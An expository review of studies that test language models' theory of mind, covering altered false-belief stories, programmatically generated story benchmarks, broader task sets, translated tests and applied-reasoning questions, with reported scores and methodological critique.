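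On the moved-object stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5 percent of the original belief questions correctly. It answered 83.3 percent correctly when someone had told the owner about the move, and 68.8 percent when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It answered none correctly when the containers were transparent or when "on" replaced "in".

A score of zero is more informative than a score of 50 percent. A model that had lost track of the story and guessed between two places would be right about half the time. A model that is wrong every time must be responding systematically to something in the story, most likely the familiar sequence in which someone leaves, the object moves, and the person comes back. Changed stories are good at exposing this reliance on a template because following the template leads to a different answer than following the facts.

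Changed stories can also make a model look more capable than it is. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored 66.7 percent with transparent containers, 71.4 percent with "on", and 93.8 percent on the question about the other person, all better than GPT-4. These scores don't necessarily show that it understood more about glass, because the right answer in all four of the changed moved-object stories is the object's real location. A model that always named the real location would get every changed story right and every original wrong. Researchers therefore have to score the two versions together, as Kosinski did with his controls.

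GPT-4 solved three-quarters of Kosinski's tasks, controls included, but none of these. It could usually adjust when the story stated what someone had seen or heard, but not when it had to infer this from the scene. Kosinski's controls state how each person learns the truth, such as Sam looking inside or her cousin telling her. None of them requires the model to work out that John can see a cat through the side of a plastic box.

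Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. People seldom write down the obvious, and a story in which someone sees exactly what is in front of him is dull, so a model's training text probably contains too many surprises. Companies also train chat models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as important, including a label that no longer matters. They conclude that models lack a robust theory of mind, and argue that failing even one such task rules out a general theory of mind. But they acknowledge that the tasks with transparent containers require knowledge of physics, which they say a blind baby presumably wouldn't have either.

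### What people do with the same items

All of this assumed that people would find the changes trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, giving Ullman's variations to 757 people as part of a study with 1,907 human participants. The GPT models again did poorly, but people also failed on half of the variations. It is unclear why, but they may have followed the familiar script or not thought about physical details such as transparency.

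The main part of the study compared published test items with newly written ones that had the same logic but different content. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 15 separate sessions each. If a model did much worse on the new items, it had probably memorised the old ones. On the false-belief stories, however, people and all three models were almost perfect on both sets. On a test of hints, LLaMA2 and people both did better on the new items, which suggests that those items were easier. Only GPT-3.5 did worse on any of the new items, on a test of social blunders that it had hardly passed with the published ones.

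These results make it unlikely that the models were just repeating published stories. The models could still have applied a learned template, and Strachan and colleagues describe their new items as a limited control for false-belief and blunder stories.

The researchers learned more by changing a single line. In the standard faux pas test, someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, and the tester asks whether the speaker knew it. The right answer is always no. LLaMA2 beat the human participants, while GPT-4 did notably worse than them, usually because it replied that the story did not provide enough information.

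The researchers then wrote stories with three possible endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion, he meets Amanda, a former classmate. She either tells him she hopes an awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, asks where the bar is, or asks him whether he still writes poetry. Amanda has probably not recognised him in the first ending and obviously has in the last. This time the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know.

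When the story's ending changed, GPT-4's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. LLaMA2 did not distinguish between the question about the bar and the question about poetry, so its earlier success may have come from a tendency to answer that speakers are ignorant. GPT-4's earlier failure seems to have come from excessive caution, since it had answered all the standard stories correctly when asked what was more likely. The standard test alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

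### Finding the missing step

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) investigated why models fail when a container is transparent. Their method, SCALPEL, edits the stories that models got wrong one step at a time. Each edit adds one fact that a reader would normally infer. If the model's score rises, it was probably failing to make that inference itself.

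In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream in the freezer, labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers used 14 such stories and asked for 20 answers to each version, swapping the foods so that a preference for one word could not affect the result.

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
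|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

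Explaining transparency made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container roughly doubled GPT-4's score, but the score was still below chance. Saying that she recognised what was inside raised it much more.

Pi and colleagues added the last two versions to rule out other explanations. An extra sentence might have made the model less likely to answer "jam" by putting more distance between the label and the answer, but the sentence about recognising the label is just as long and helped only slightly. Mentioning Anna's thoughts might have prompted the model to consider her mind, but saying that she visualised the contents helped much less than saying that she recognised them.

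The researchers conclude that these models did more than match patterns, since the edited stories were no more similar to the original tasks than the unedited ones were. They also think the models fell short of a robust theory of mind, because the step from seeing something to recognising it is arguably part of one. That is reasonable, but the successful edit, which states that Anna recognises what is in the container, almost states that she knows it is ice cream. GPT-4 no longer had to work out what she knew, only to use that knowledge to explain her delight.

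Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use the same results to argue that many failures on Ullman's stories come from a limited understanding of the world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. They suggest that a model that has only read about transparent bags has trouble inferring what a person would see. The table supports this only in part. If the models had only needed to learn that people can see into the container, the third version should have helped. They needed the connection between an open view and what Anna knew, which involves understanding minds as much as understanding transparent materials.

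### Newer models and newly written items

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that frontier models match people on many theory of mind tests but remain brittle under simple changes. But the changes that defeated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no longer cause failures as reliably. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues published results for new items based on Ullman's principles. They wrote their own because Ullman's exact stories are public and newer models may have trained on them. In one new item, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains children's toys but is labeled "nike shoes".

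The researchers tested the same five model settings as on the Sally-Anne stories, counting Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning as two settings. Each item had two questions, and they scored both the answer and the reasoning. The averages below separate the ten questions on the five easier items from those on the two hardest items (2A and 2B), with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Five other items | 2A | 2B |
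|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it, writes a label for it and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box and written the label. That earned half the points. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that Claude already had the ability and that reasoning makes it more reliable. But the researchers' question may also have been a hint that the first answer was wrong.

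Some of the marks that models lost on the easier items may reflect problems with the items more than the models' ability. GPT-5 scored zero on a question about which way Jake will turn his car when he sees a road sign he can't read, but nothing in the story determines the answer. In another item, a friend has told Jake that the shoe box contains toys, and the model must judge whether it is true that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, "is delighted to find it". R1 reasoned that he should not be delighted, since he knew there were no shoes, but then decided that the statement must be true because the text described him as delighted.

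Each kind of change also appears in only one story, which makes it hard to tell whether a success is dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows how far single-attempt accuracy can exceed consistent success in Google DeepMind's test of elementary tasks outside social reasoning, such as logic, vision and arithmetic. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, but on average they succeeded consistently across repeated runs and all four related prompts in only 85.8 percent of cases.

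### Do the two hardest items have a right answer?

In item 2A, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves it to an aquarium and leaves. Adu returns to the room, and the story ends with the statement that he "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". The model must say where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. Item 2B has the same plot, except that Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues expect the answers "aquarium" and "suitcase", because Adu can see the flower as soon as he looks in its direction.

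The wording allows other answers. Neither story says that Adu looks around. When he opens the door, he presumably still believes that the flower is where he left it, and a reader may reasonably think the question is about that moment. "Will look for" is also an odd way to describe someone finding an object in plain sight. The last sentence, which Ullman's stories also contain, encourages the reader to think of Adu as mistaken. But it would be true even if he spotted the flower immediately, since he still wouldn't know how it got there.

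Ullman's version of the "on" story was clearer because it said that John looked around the room. For the transparent containers, he reported that GPT-3.5 made the same mistake even when he added that John looked carefully. He also tried opaque containers with the cat's tail sticking out of the box, and the model still answered wrongly. De Haan and colleagues report no such versions for the newer models, and no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The scores of zero therefore show that all five settings failed to give the intended answer on 2B, and that all but GPT-5 failed to do so on 2A, but they don't show that the models' answers were unreasonable.

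They also wrote an item of Ullman's cleanest kind, about the person who moved the object, but their results do not include it. This is unfortunate because a wrong answer to that item would have been much harder to attribute to the wording or to the difficulty of picturing a room.

### When a model recognises the test

Claude's reasoning on 2B is more revealing than its score. Claude listed the events correctly, including the move from the chest to the suitcase, and noted that Adu had been away. Then it wrote, "This is a classic false belief task", and concluded that he would look on the chest. It did not mention that the flower was now in the open. Claude seems to have recognised a familiar story and overlooked the one detail that had changed.

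De Haan and colleagues don't think so, because newer models have improved so much on other social tests. All five settings got perfect scores on stories involving lies, pretending, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and made only a few partial errors on sarcasm and double bluffs. They think 2A and 2B are difficult because a reader has to picture the room. People do this without noticing, while a model working from words has to take several extra steps.

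They point to another mistake that might have the same cause. In one story, a boy cleans a kitchen and spills flour everywhere, and his father comes in and remarks on how clean it is. Claude and Grok 3 mini raised the possibility of sarcasm but answered that the father had not yet noticed the mess, which is implausible with flour all over the kitchen.

The contrast between the see-through shoe box and item 2A supports their explanation. The shoe-box story states that you can see what is inside, and Claude did well on it in all four reasoning settings. In 2A, the reader has to infer that the contents are visible. But success on other tests cannot show how Claude answered 2A. A model may be able to reason about sarcasm and still use a template when a story closely resembles Sally-Anne. Those other tests may also be familiar, since the set that includes lies and double bluffs dates from 1994.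 Nor can the written reasoning establish how Claude answered, because the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't always reflect what led to the answer.

The see-through box may be becoming less useful as a surprise, because many papers have discussed Ullman's changes since 2023, and Shapira and colleagues released a whole set of them. A newly written shoe-box story avoids the published wording but keeps the published twist. A model could have learned that transparent containers are a common trick in such tests and pass this item by following that newer template. Item 2A, with its aquarium and bag of water, hides the trick better, but its ambiguity makes a failure harder to interpret.

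Better versions of 2A and 2B would follow the SCALPEL method. One could add that Adu looks around the room, and another that he notices the flower. A separate question could test whether the model can identify what is visible from the doorway. If a model correctly reported that the flower was visible and that Adu was looking at it, but still predicted that he would search the chest, that would be strong evidence that it was following a template.

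A model that fails a changed false-belief story should also get a matching story about a photograph, because its difficulty may not be specific to minds. In the photograph story, someone photographs an object that is later moved, so the photograph shows it in its old place. Answering questions about the photograph requires keeping an outdated record separate from the present facts, but it doesn't require tracking anyone's beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) found that a language model used some of the same internal mechanisms for false beliefs and false photographs. If a model fails both stories in the same way, it may have trouble with outdated information in general.

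## Tests built from newly generated stories

Altering familiar stories by hand produces only a few test items at a time, and a model may have seen the same change before. A computer program can generate thousands of new stories and work out the correct answers as it writes them.

The program keeps one record of where things are and another of what each character believes. Every event changes these records according to fixed rules. A character who sees an object move updates her belief about where it is, while a character who misses the move keeps the old belief. The character who saw the move changes her view of what someone else believes only if she has reason to think that he knows about it too.

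Suppose Priya and Omar are in a study with a hidden camera that only Omar knows about. The program generates five events and updates its records after each.

| Event | Who sees it | Passport's real place | Priya thinks | Omar thinks | Priya thinks Omar thinks | Omar thinks Priya thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Priya puts her passport in the drawer | Both | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
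| 2. Omar leaves the study | Both | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 3. Priya moves the passport to the suitcase | Priya | Suitcase | Suitcase | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 4. Omar watches a recording of event 3 | Omar | Suitcase | Suitcase | Suitcase | Drawer | Suitcase |
| 5. Priya moves the passport to the safe | Priya | Safe | Safe | Suitcase | Drawer | Suitcase |

At the end, the passport is in the safe, Omar thinks it is in the suitcase, and Priya thinks he believes it is in the drawer. A model that always names the first or the last place in the story will get some of the questions wrong. The program can turn any cell of the table into a question whose answer is already recorded. But the number of beliefs to record grows quickly with each order. With four characters and one object, there are 4 first-order beliefs, 12 second-order and 36 third-order, not counting people's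 beliefs about their own beliefs.

Randomly generated stories rarely make a good test. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 random stories in which two to four people entered and left rooms and moved objects. Regardless of the number of people and moves, the characters' beliefs never differed in at least 78 percent of the stories, so a model could answer every question by tracking only what had actually happened. Test designers therefore need a way to steer the program towards stories in which people believe different things.

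### Filling in a template

One way to produce new stories is to fix the plot in advance and generate only the details. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built a test called BigToM this way in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. In their template, a person wants something, sees an object in a certain state and forms a belief about it. Something then changes the object, and the person either notices or doesn't. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part of the template.

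In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version and misses it in the false-belief version. The researchers made 25 versions of each of 200 stories by choosing which sentences to include, which gave them 5,000 items.

They focused on three kinds of question. A forward-belief question asks what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, given what she saw. A forward-action question asks what she will do. A backward-belief question asks the model to infer what she believed from what she did, when the story doesn't say whether she saw the swap.

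A model got credit for a false-belief item only if it also answered the true-belief version correctly. Without worked examples, the March 2023 GPT-4 model got both versions right 97 percent of the time for forward belief, 79 percent for forward action and 40 percent for backward belief. People also found backward questions difficult, answering 82 percent of the true-belief versions and 72 percent of the false-belief versions correctly. Some backward questions may not have a clear answer, because an action is often weak evidence of what someone noticed.

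GPT-4 was tested on stories it had helped to write. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the result, because a model can write a plausible sentence about swapped milk and still fail to infer what Noor believes from the assembled story. They also had Anthropic's Claude 2 generate a second set, on which GPT-4 scored about as well as before and better than Claude 2.

A more practical problem is that some items are flawed. Gandhi and colleagues found common-sense errors in about 3 percent of the generated stories. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reused part of BigToM but discarded 50 of 1,250 questions because the stories left out an event the answer depended on.

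### Searching for stories that models get wrong

Sclar and colleagues did not fix the plot. Their program, ExploreToM, searches for plots that a particular model misunderstands. It works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes a setting, including names, rooms, objects and topics of conversation.
2. The program builds sequences of events from a small story language. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (by salting an apple, for example), or talk privately or in front of everyone. Programmers have written rules for how each action affects the facts and everyone's beliefs. A character may also watch in secret, or miss something in the same room because of a phone.
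3. A search picks out sequences about which the chosen model answers questions wrongly.
4. A language model turns the events into prose, one at a time, and another check by a language model looks for changes to anyone's beliefs.

The search uses A*, a method best known for finding the shortest route between two places. It gives each unfinished story a score and prefers to extend the stories with the lowest scores:

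f = g + h, where h = 0.1 × (1 − c)

Here g is the share of questions about the story so far that the model answers correctly. The researchers also set requirements for the finished story, such as three people and two rooms, and c is the share of 50 random continuations that meet them. Suppose the model gets 40 percent of the questions right on one unfinished story, and 30 of the 50 continuations meet the requirements. The score is 0.40 + 0.04, or 0.44. If the model gets 50 percent right on a second story, that story scores at least 0.50 even if every continuation meets the requirements, so the search ranks the first story ahead of it.

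The researchers tested models mainly on the bare events, which were more reliable than the prose. On 100 questions of each kind, a human reader agreed with the program's answers 99 percent of the time for bare events and 89 percent for prose. The prose was also easier for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, partly because the rewriting sometimes stated what a character was thinking.

In December 2024, Sclar and colleagues ran the search separately against Llama 3.1 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, using 18 combinations of actions and settings. On each model's worst combination, Llama and Mixtral got 0 percent of first-order questions right and GPT-4o got 9 percent. But GPT-4o got 77 percent right on its best combination, in which characters could hold private conversations.

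Even the average scores depend on which model the search was designed to challenge. The researchers sampled 1,000 belief questions from each model's set and gave them to all three models. The samples included second-order questions, which the search had not targeted.

| Stories chosen to defeat | Llama 3.1 70B correct | GPT-4o correct | Mixtral 8x7B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
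| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Each model did worst on the stories chosen to make it fail. GPT-4o scored 13 points higher on the stories chosen for Mixtral than on those chosen for GPT-4o. It could score even higher on ordinary stories, because a search for Mixtral's mistakes also favours difficult stories.

Selecting stories that a model fails on can lower its score even when those stories are no harder than the rest. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and we ask it ten questions about each of 50 stories. If we keep only the story with the lowest score, that score will average about 65 percent by chance alone. If the model answered the same questions again, it would average about 90 percent. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes more than this, so chance probably explains only part of the low scores. Researchers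 can still use the selected stories to find a model's weaknesses, but not to measure its general ability.

Many of those weaknesses had little to do with different people believing different things. About half of ExploreToM's questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model needed only to keep track of events. The models did worse on these than on the others. GPT-4o, for example, got 37 percent of them right, compared with 58 percent of the questions whose answers depended on the character. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models were poor at tracking facts, which anyone must do before tracking beliefs about them. (They also used the stories to train a model, which raises separate questions about whether the training carries over to other tasks.)

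The A* search may matter less than keeping difficult stories. In a comparison using Llama, Sclar and colleagues also generated many stories and simply kept the hardest. The stories from the A* search were 1.6 actions shorter on average than these, but lowered accuracy by only two more points.

### Controlling who is misled and for how long

A designer can also choose the few events that create a false belief and leave the rest to chance. Getachew and Saparov (2025) do this in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* with a program called StorySim. The user writes a storyboard listing the characters, the places they can go, the length of the story and any events that must happen at particular moments. The program fills the gaps with random events that do not interfere with the storyboard.

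A typical story has eight characters, six locations and 100 events, and in nearly every event someone enters a room. At the tenth event, Bob and Alice are in the same room. Alice then leaves for a second room, and Bob sees where she goes. Later, while Bob is elsewhere, Alice moves to a third room and stays there. The model must say where Bob thinks she is, and the right answer is the second room.

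The researchers call the number of events between Alice's two moves the mislead distance. They varied it to test whether models were more likely to name Alice's real location when she had moved there more recently, and found no significant evidence of this. When models named a wrong room, they most often named the one where Bob and Alice had first met.

StorySim also compared a familiar plot with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 were correct every time on a five-event copy of the Sally-Anne structure. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 got 75 percent right and R1 got 87 percent. Length cannot explain the difference. Familiarity is a likely reason, though a series of random movements may also be harder to follow than a simple plot about a hidden toy.

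To check that the stories were new, Getachew and Saparov searched them for five-word sequences that also appeared in C4, a large collection of web pages often used to train language models. They found no matches in the stories from their main first-order experiment or in the paraphrased versions. This makes it unlikely that models had read the stories, but sentences such as "Charlie enters room_3" are rare on the web anyway. A model could also know the pattern of events from stories with different wording.

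People found the stories manageable. Twelve university students who had never seen the task before answered 50 questions each and averaged 96 percent.

The researchers next compared questions about beliefs with questions about events. Each model read 100 stories of 100 events each and answered a second-order belief question, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. It also got a matching event question with the same answer, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. In tests in the first half of 2026, all the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, did much worse on the belief questions. GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4 were only nine points apart on those questions.

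This comparison is a useful control because it shows that models could often find the relevant event in a long story. But the event question specifies which event to look for. To answer the belief question, a model must first work that out from who was present and when. The gap might therefore come from difficulty with beliefs or from the extra search that the belief question requires.

The researchers marked some responses wrong because they gave no definite answer. GPT-4 often replied that there was not enough information, much as it had on the standard faux pas stories. R1 sometimes ran out of space while listing everyone's movements, before reaching a conclusion. Counting these responses as mistakes is fair in a test of performance, but they tell us little about how either model understands beliefs.

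GPT-4's cautious answers are also understandable. If everyone in a building keeps changing rooms, a sensible Bob would not assume that Alice is still where he saw her go dozens of events ago. StorySim assumes that he does, because under its rules beliefs never weaken over time. The instructions told models that every question had an answer in the story, and the students evidently accepted this. A model that answers otherwise may be following the instructions badly but describing realistically what Bob would believe.

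### What a bookkeeping program could do

An ordinary program with no understanding of people could pass StorySim's belief questions and those about ExploreToM's bare events. The generators contain most of the code for this, because they keep the records that supply the answers. The program would only need to convert the standard sentences back into those records.

Unlike Block's lookup table, the program would generalise in a limited sense, because its few rules would handle an enormous number of stories, including ones it had never processed. But it would have no rule for a character who tells a lie or puts the passport in a glass box until a programmer wrote one. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that they have to program each new type of action by hand.

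Generated stories have new content and often a new order of events, but the kinds of event and the rules connecting them to characters' beliefs stay the same. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has not merely memorised plots, but weaker evidence that it could handle a kind of situation that its makers or the test's makers had not thought of.

This limit comes from the method's main advantage, because a program can guarantee the right answers only in a world simple enough to program. Wei, Ni and colleagues argue in *MovieGraph-ToM* that short, artificial stories miss the complexity of social life, so they built a test of about 65,600 questions from 30 feature films. These stories are richer, but the answers are less certain because no set of rules generates the characters' beliefs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed what each character believed or wanted, other models checked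 its proposals, and a human expert or another specially trained model settled disagreements.

### Widening the range of tasks

Tong and colleagues released CogToM in January 2026. They collected 46 kinds of task about emotions, desires, intentions, perception, knowledge, beliefs and indirect speech, instead of generating many variations on who saw an object move. A program that tracks locations would not help with most of these tasks, such as recognising a hint or working out why someone is hiding disappointment.

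The researchers wrote or adapted a few examples of most tasks and used GPT-5.1 to produce more. Two trained annotators then separately answered each new question. If their answers differed from each other or from GPT-5.1's, an expert revised or removed the question. This makes the answers more reliable but may favour GPT-5.1, because some questions it would have got wrong may no longer be in the test. If so, the advantage did not put GPT-5.1 clearly ahead, since the best open models scored about as well.

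Accuracy rose over time: Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, scored roughly 45 to 55 percent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored over 80 percent in late 2025. Most scores on emotions, desires and indirect speech were between 80 and 95 percent. Scores were by far the lowest on perception tasks, which require a model to work out what someone sees from another position. The median score on these tasks was about 20 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

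Such a low score probably reflects a consistent mistake, such as describing the scene from the wrong position. But the 300 questions use only five arrangements, so a model that misunderstands one may get dozens of questions wrong. GPT-5.1 could not write usable new examples of the spatial task, so Tong and colleagues took five sets of examples and had a script swap in different objects.

The researchers also found low scores on tasks that young children manage. GPT-5.1 got 96 percent on a task about hidden emotions but 62 percent on the See-Know task, in which the model must judge whether someone who has not perceived something can know about it. Average accuracy across all the models was about 60 percent on the "yummy-yucky" task, in which the model must recognise that one person may like a food that another finds disgusting. Tong and colleagues suggest that models learn about minds in a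 different order from children, perhaps because they learn from text and have no experience of perceiving things. They do not test this explanation directly.

Models did far better on the kinds of task that earlier language-model tests had covered than on the ones CogToM added, where many questions had average accuracies below 60 percent. The added tasks were new to language-model testing, but psychologists published the See-Know task in 1989 and the yummy-yucky task in 1997, so the models' training data may well have included descriptions of both. The lower scores may therefore not be due to unfamiliarity, and the added tasks may just be harder for models.

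In October 2026, Chung and colleagues published newer scores on parts of CogToM, BigToM and two older sets of generated stories, ToMi and Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM includes beliefs up to the fourth order. The language models answered multiple-choice questions.

| Test | Random guessing | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| CogToM (English) | 25% | 81.5% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
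| ToMi | 50% | 70.9% | 59.1% | 72.4% |
| Hi-ToM | About 7% | 64.9% | 41.6% | 55.8% |

Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, matched or beat a 2026 model on two of the four tests. This is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Gandhi and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4 struggled with BigToM's harder questions, and Tong and colleagues found steady progress over time. Differences in prompts and choice of questions may explain the discrepancy. Chung and colleagues also tested Jev, a system built to choose between given options instead of writing text. It scored 89.2 percent on BigToM and 81.3 percent on CogToM.

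A low score on ToMi is also difficult to interpret. Its stories have been public since 2019, so newer models could easily have learned them, yet GPT-5.6 Luna got nearly three in ten questions wrong. Gandhi and colleagues had already complained that ToMi's stories are often unclear about what the characters can see, so some of the mistakes may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous story.

### The same problem in another language

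Changing the language of a story makes it less familiar without changing who knows what. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models this way in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. They had GPT-4o translate stories and conversations from three existing tests, and three people per language corrected the translations. They also replaced English names with labels such as "Person 1", since a name might affect a model's answer.

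Every version included questions about both facts and beliefs. In the part based on FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, models answered the factual questions well in all five languages, but their answers about beliefs were usually much worse and varied more. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Japanese than in Chinese. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.8 percent in English, its best language, and 42.1 percent in Japanese.

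The factual questions make it unlikely that the models simply failed to understand the translations. Belief questions are harder, though, because a model must combine several parts of a long conversation, and small weaknesses in a language could add up. Even so, a model with a reliable method for tracking beliefs should not change its answer so often when only the language changes.

DeepSeek R1 was the exception, doing well on beliefs in every language. It scored higher in Chinese (84.3 percent) than in English (75.5 percent). The original conversations were in English, so a model that relied on having memorised them should have scored higher in English.

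Tong and colleagues found much smaller differences between languages. They wrote CogToM in Chinese and translated it into English, and most of the models they tested had nearly the same average score in both. The two results are compatible because a model can answer the same number of questions correctly in each language but miss different ones. CogToM's scenes are also much shorter than FANToM's conversations, so small misunderstandings have less chance to build up.

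XToM tests language more than culture, since the people in the translated stories still do the same things. *Multi-ToM* (Sadhu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) also considers cultural context. Chan and colleagues point out that it relied on machine translation, though Sadhu's team checked the results by translating many samples back. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), the major tests mostly reflect Western settings and norms.

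A controlled test of culture would keep the same belief problem but change a custom it depends on. In one version, a host sees that a guest's coat is missing from the hook and concludes that he has left. In the other, she reaches the same conclusion because his shoes are missing from beside the door. In both, the guest has lent the item to someone else and is still upstairs. A model that can infer how the host reached her conclusion should predict the same false belief in both versions.

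## Tests that ask for the same reasoning in another form

A model that can infer what someone believes should use that inference consistently across different tasks. If it answers that Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, it should also predict that she will look there, and it shouldn't call her foolish for doing so. Researchers can test this by changing the question or the setting while keeping the reasoning the same. A model that has learned only the usual answers to one kind of question will then contradict itself.

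### Three questions about a can of crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, used stories of just two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

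The first question is explicit, because it asks directly about Mary's state of mind. The other two are applied: the model has to work out for itself that her state of mind matters. (Neither tests functional theory of mind, in which a system adapts its own actions to someone else.)

The stories avoid words such as "see", "notice" and "believe", so a reader has to infer that Mary missed the mould from knowing that people can't see into a sealed can. The stories cover ten everyday situations, including second-hand goods with hidden faults, misconduct out of sight and information on locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three people all judged valid.

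Their newest model is the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Random guessing would score 50 percent on every question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

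All six models almost always recognised that the character didn't know, but did much worse when they had to use this fact. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released about a year earlier.

GPT-4o scored 15.3 percent, far below chance, so it was not guessing. In most stories it judged the character as if she knew what the reader knew. Its written reasoning on another story shows how this can happen. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. It reasoned that the snake would make him concerned for safety, without considering how he could know about it. When the researchers asked directly whether he knew, it answered correctly.

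Models could contradict their own predictions. In one type of story, a therapist recommends a cream to an athlete without mentioning that it contains a banned substance. Models usually predicted correctly that the athlete would buy it, then often judged the purchase unreasonable.

### Is the gap real?

The word "reasonable" could be ambiguous, since paying for mouldy crisps is reasonable given what Mary knows but unfortunate given the facts. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, such as asking whether it was wrong of her to pay, and the three models they tested this way never scored above 30 percent. They also gave people 50 of the stories, and people's accuracy fell much less from the first question to the third than the models' did. This comparison somewhat favours people, because human checkers had already agreed on the stories, but it makes it unlikely that wording alone explains the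 models' results.

The lack of a true-belief control is a more serious problem. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question would score 100 percent on it. Gu and colleagues defend the design by arguing that when a character knows the truth, a model could predict correctly from the facts alone. That is true of a single story, but a matched pair would be more informative. If the crisps came in a clear bag and Mary looked at the mould before walking to the cashier, the expected answers would all change. Without such pairs, the near-perfect scores on the first question may overstate how well models work out what people know, and the gap between knowing and applying may be smaller than it looks.

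The gap also varies with the situation. Models were best at predicting behaviour in stories about health products, perhaps because safety training has made them more alert to such topics. Three of the models did better than usual, though still badly, on the judgement question when an object was in a misleading or unusual container. Gu and colleagues point out that these stories resemble the Smarties task, so familiarity may have helped.

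### Reminding a model of its own answer

If a model correctly answers that Mary is unaware but doesn't use this, a reminder might help. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking an applied question. They also tried a general instruction to think step by step, and a specific one that added "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of."

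| Help | GPT-4o: behaviour | GPT-4o: judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| Think about awareness | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| Reminder and awareness | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

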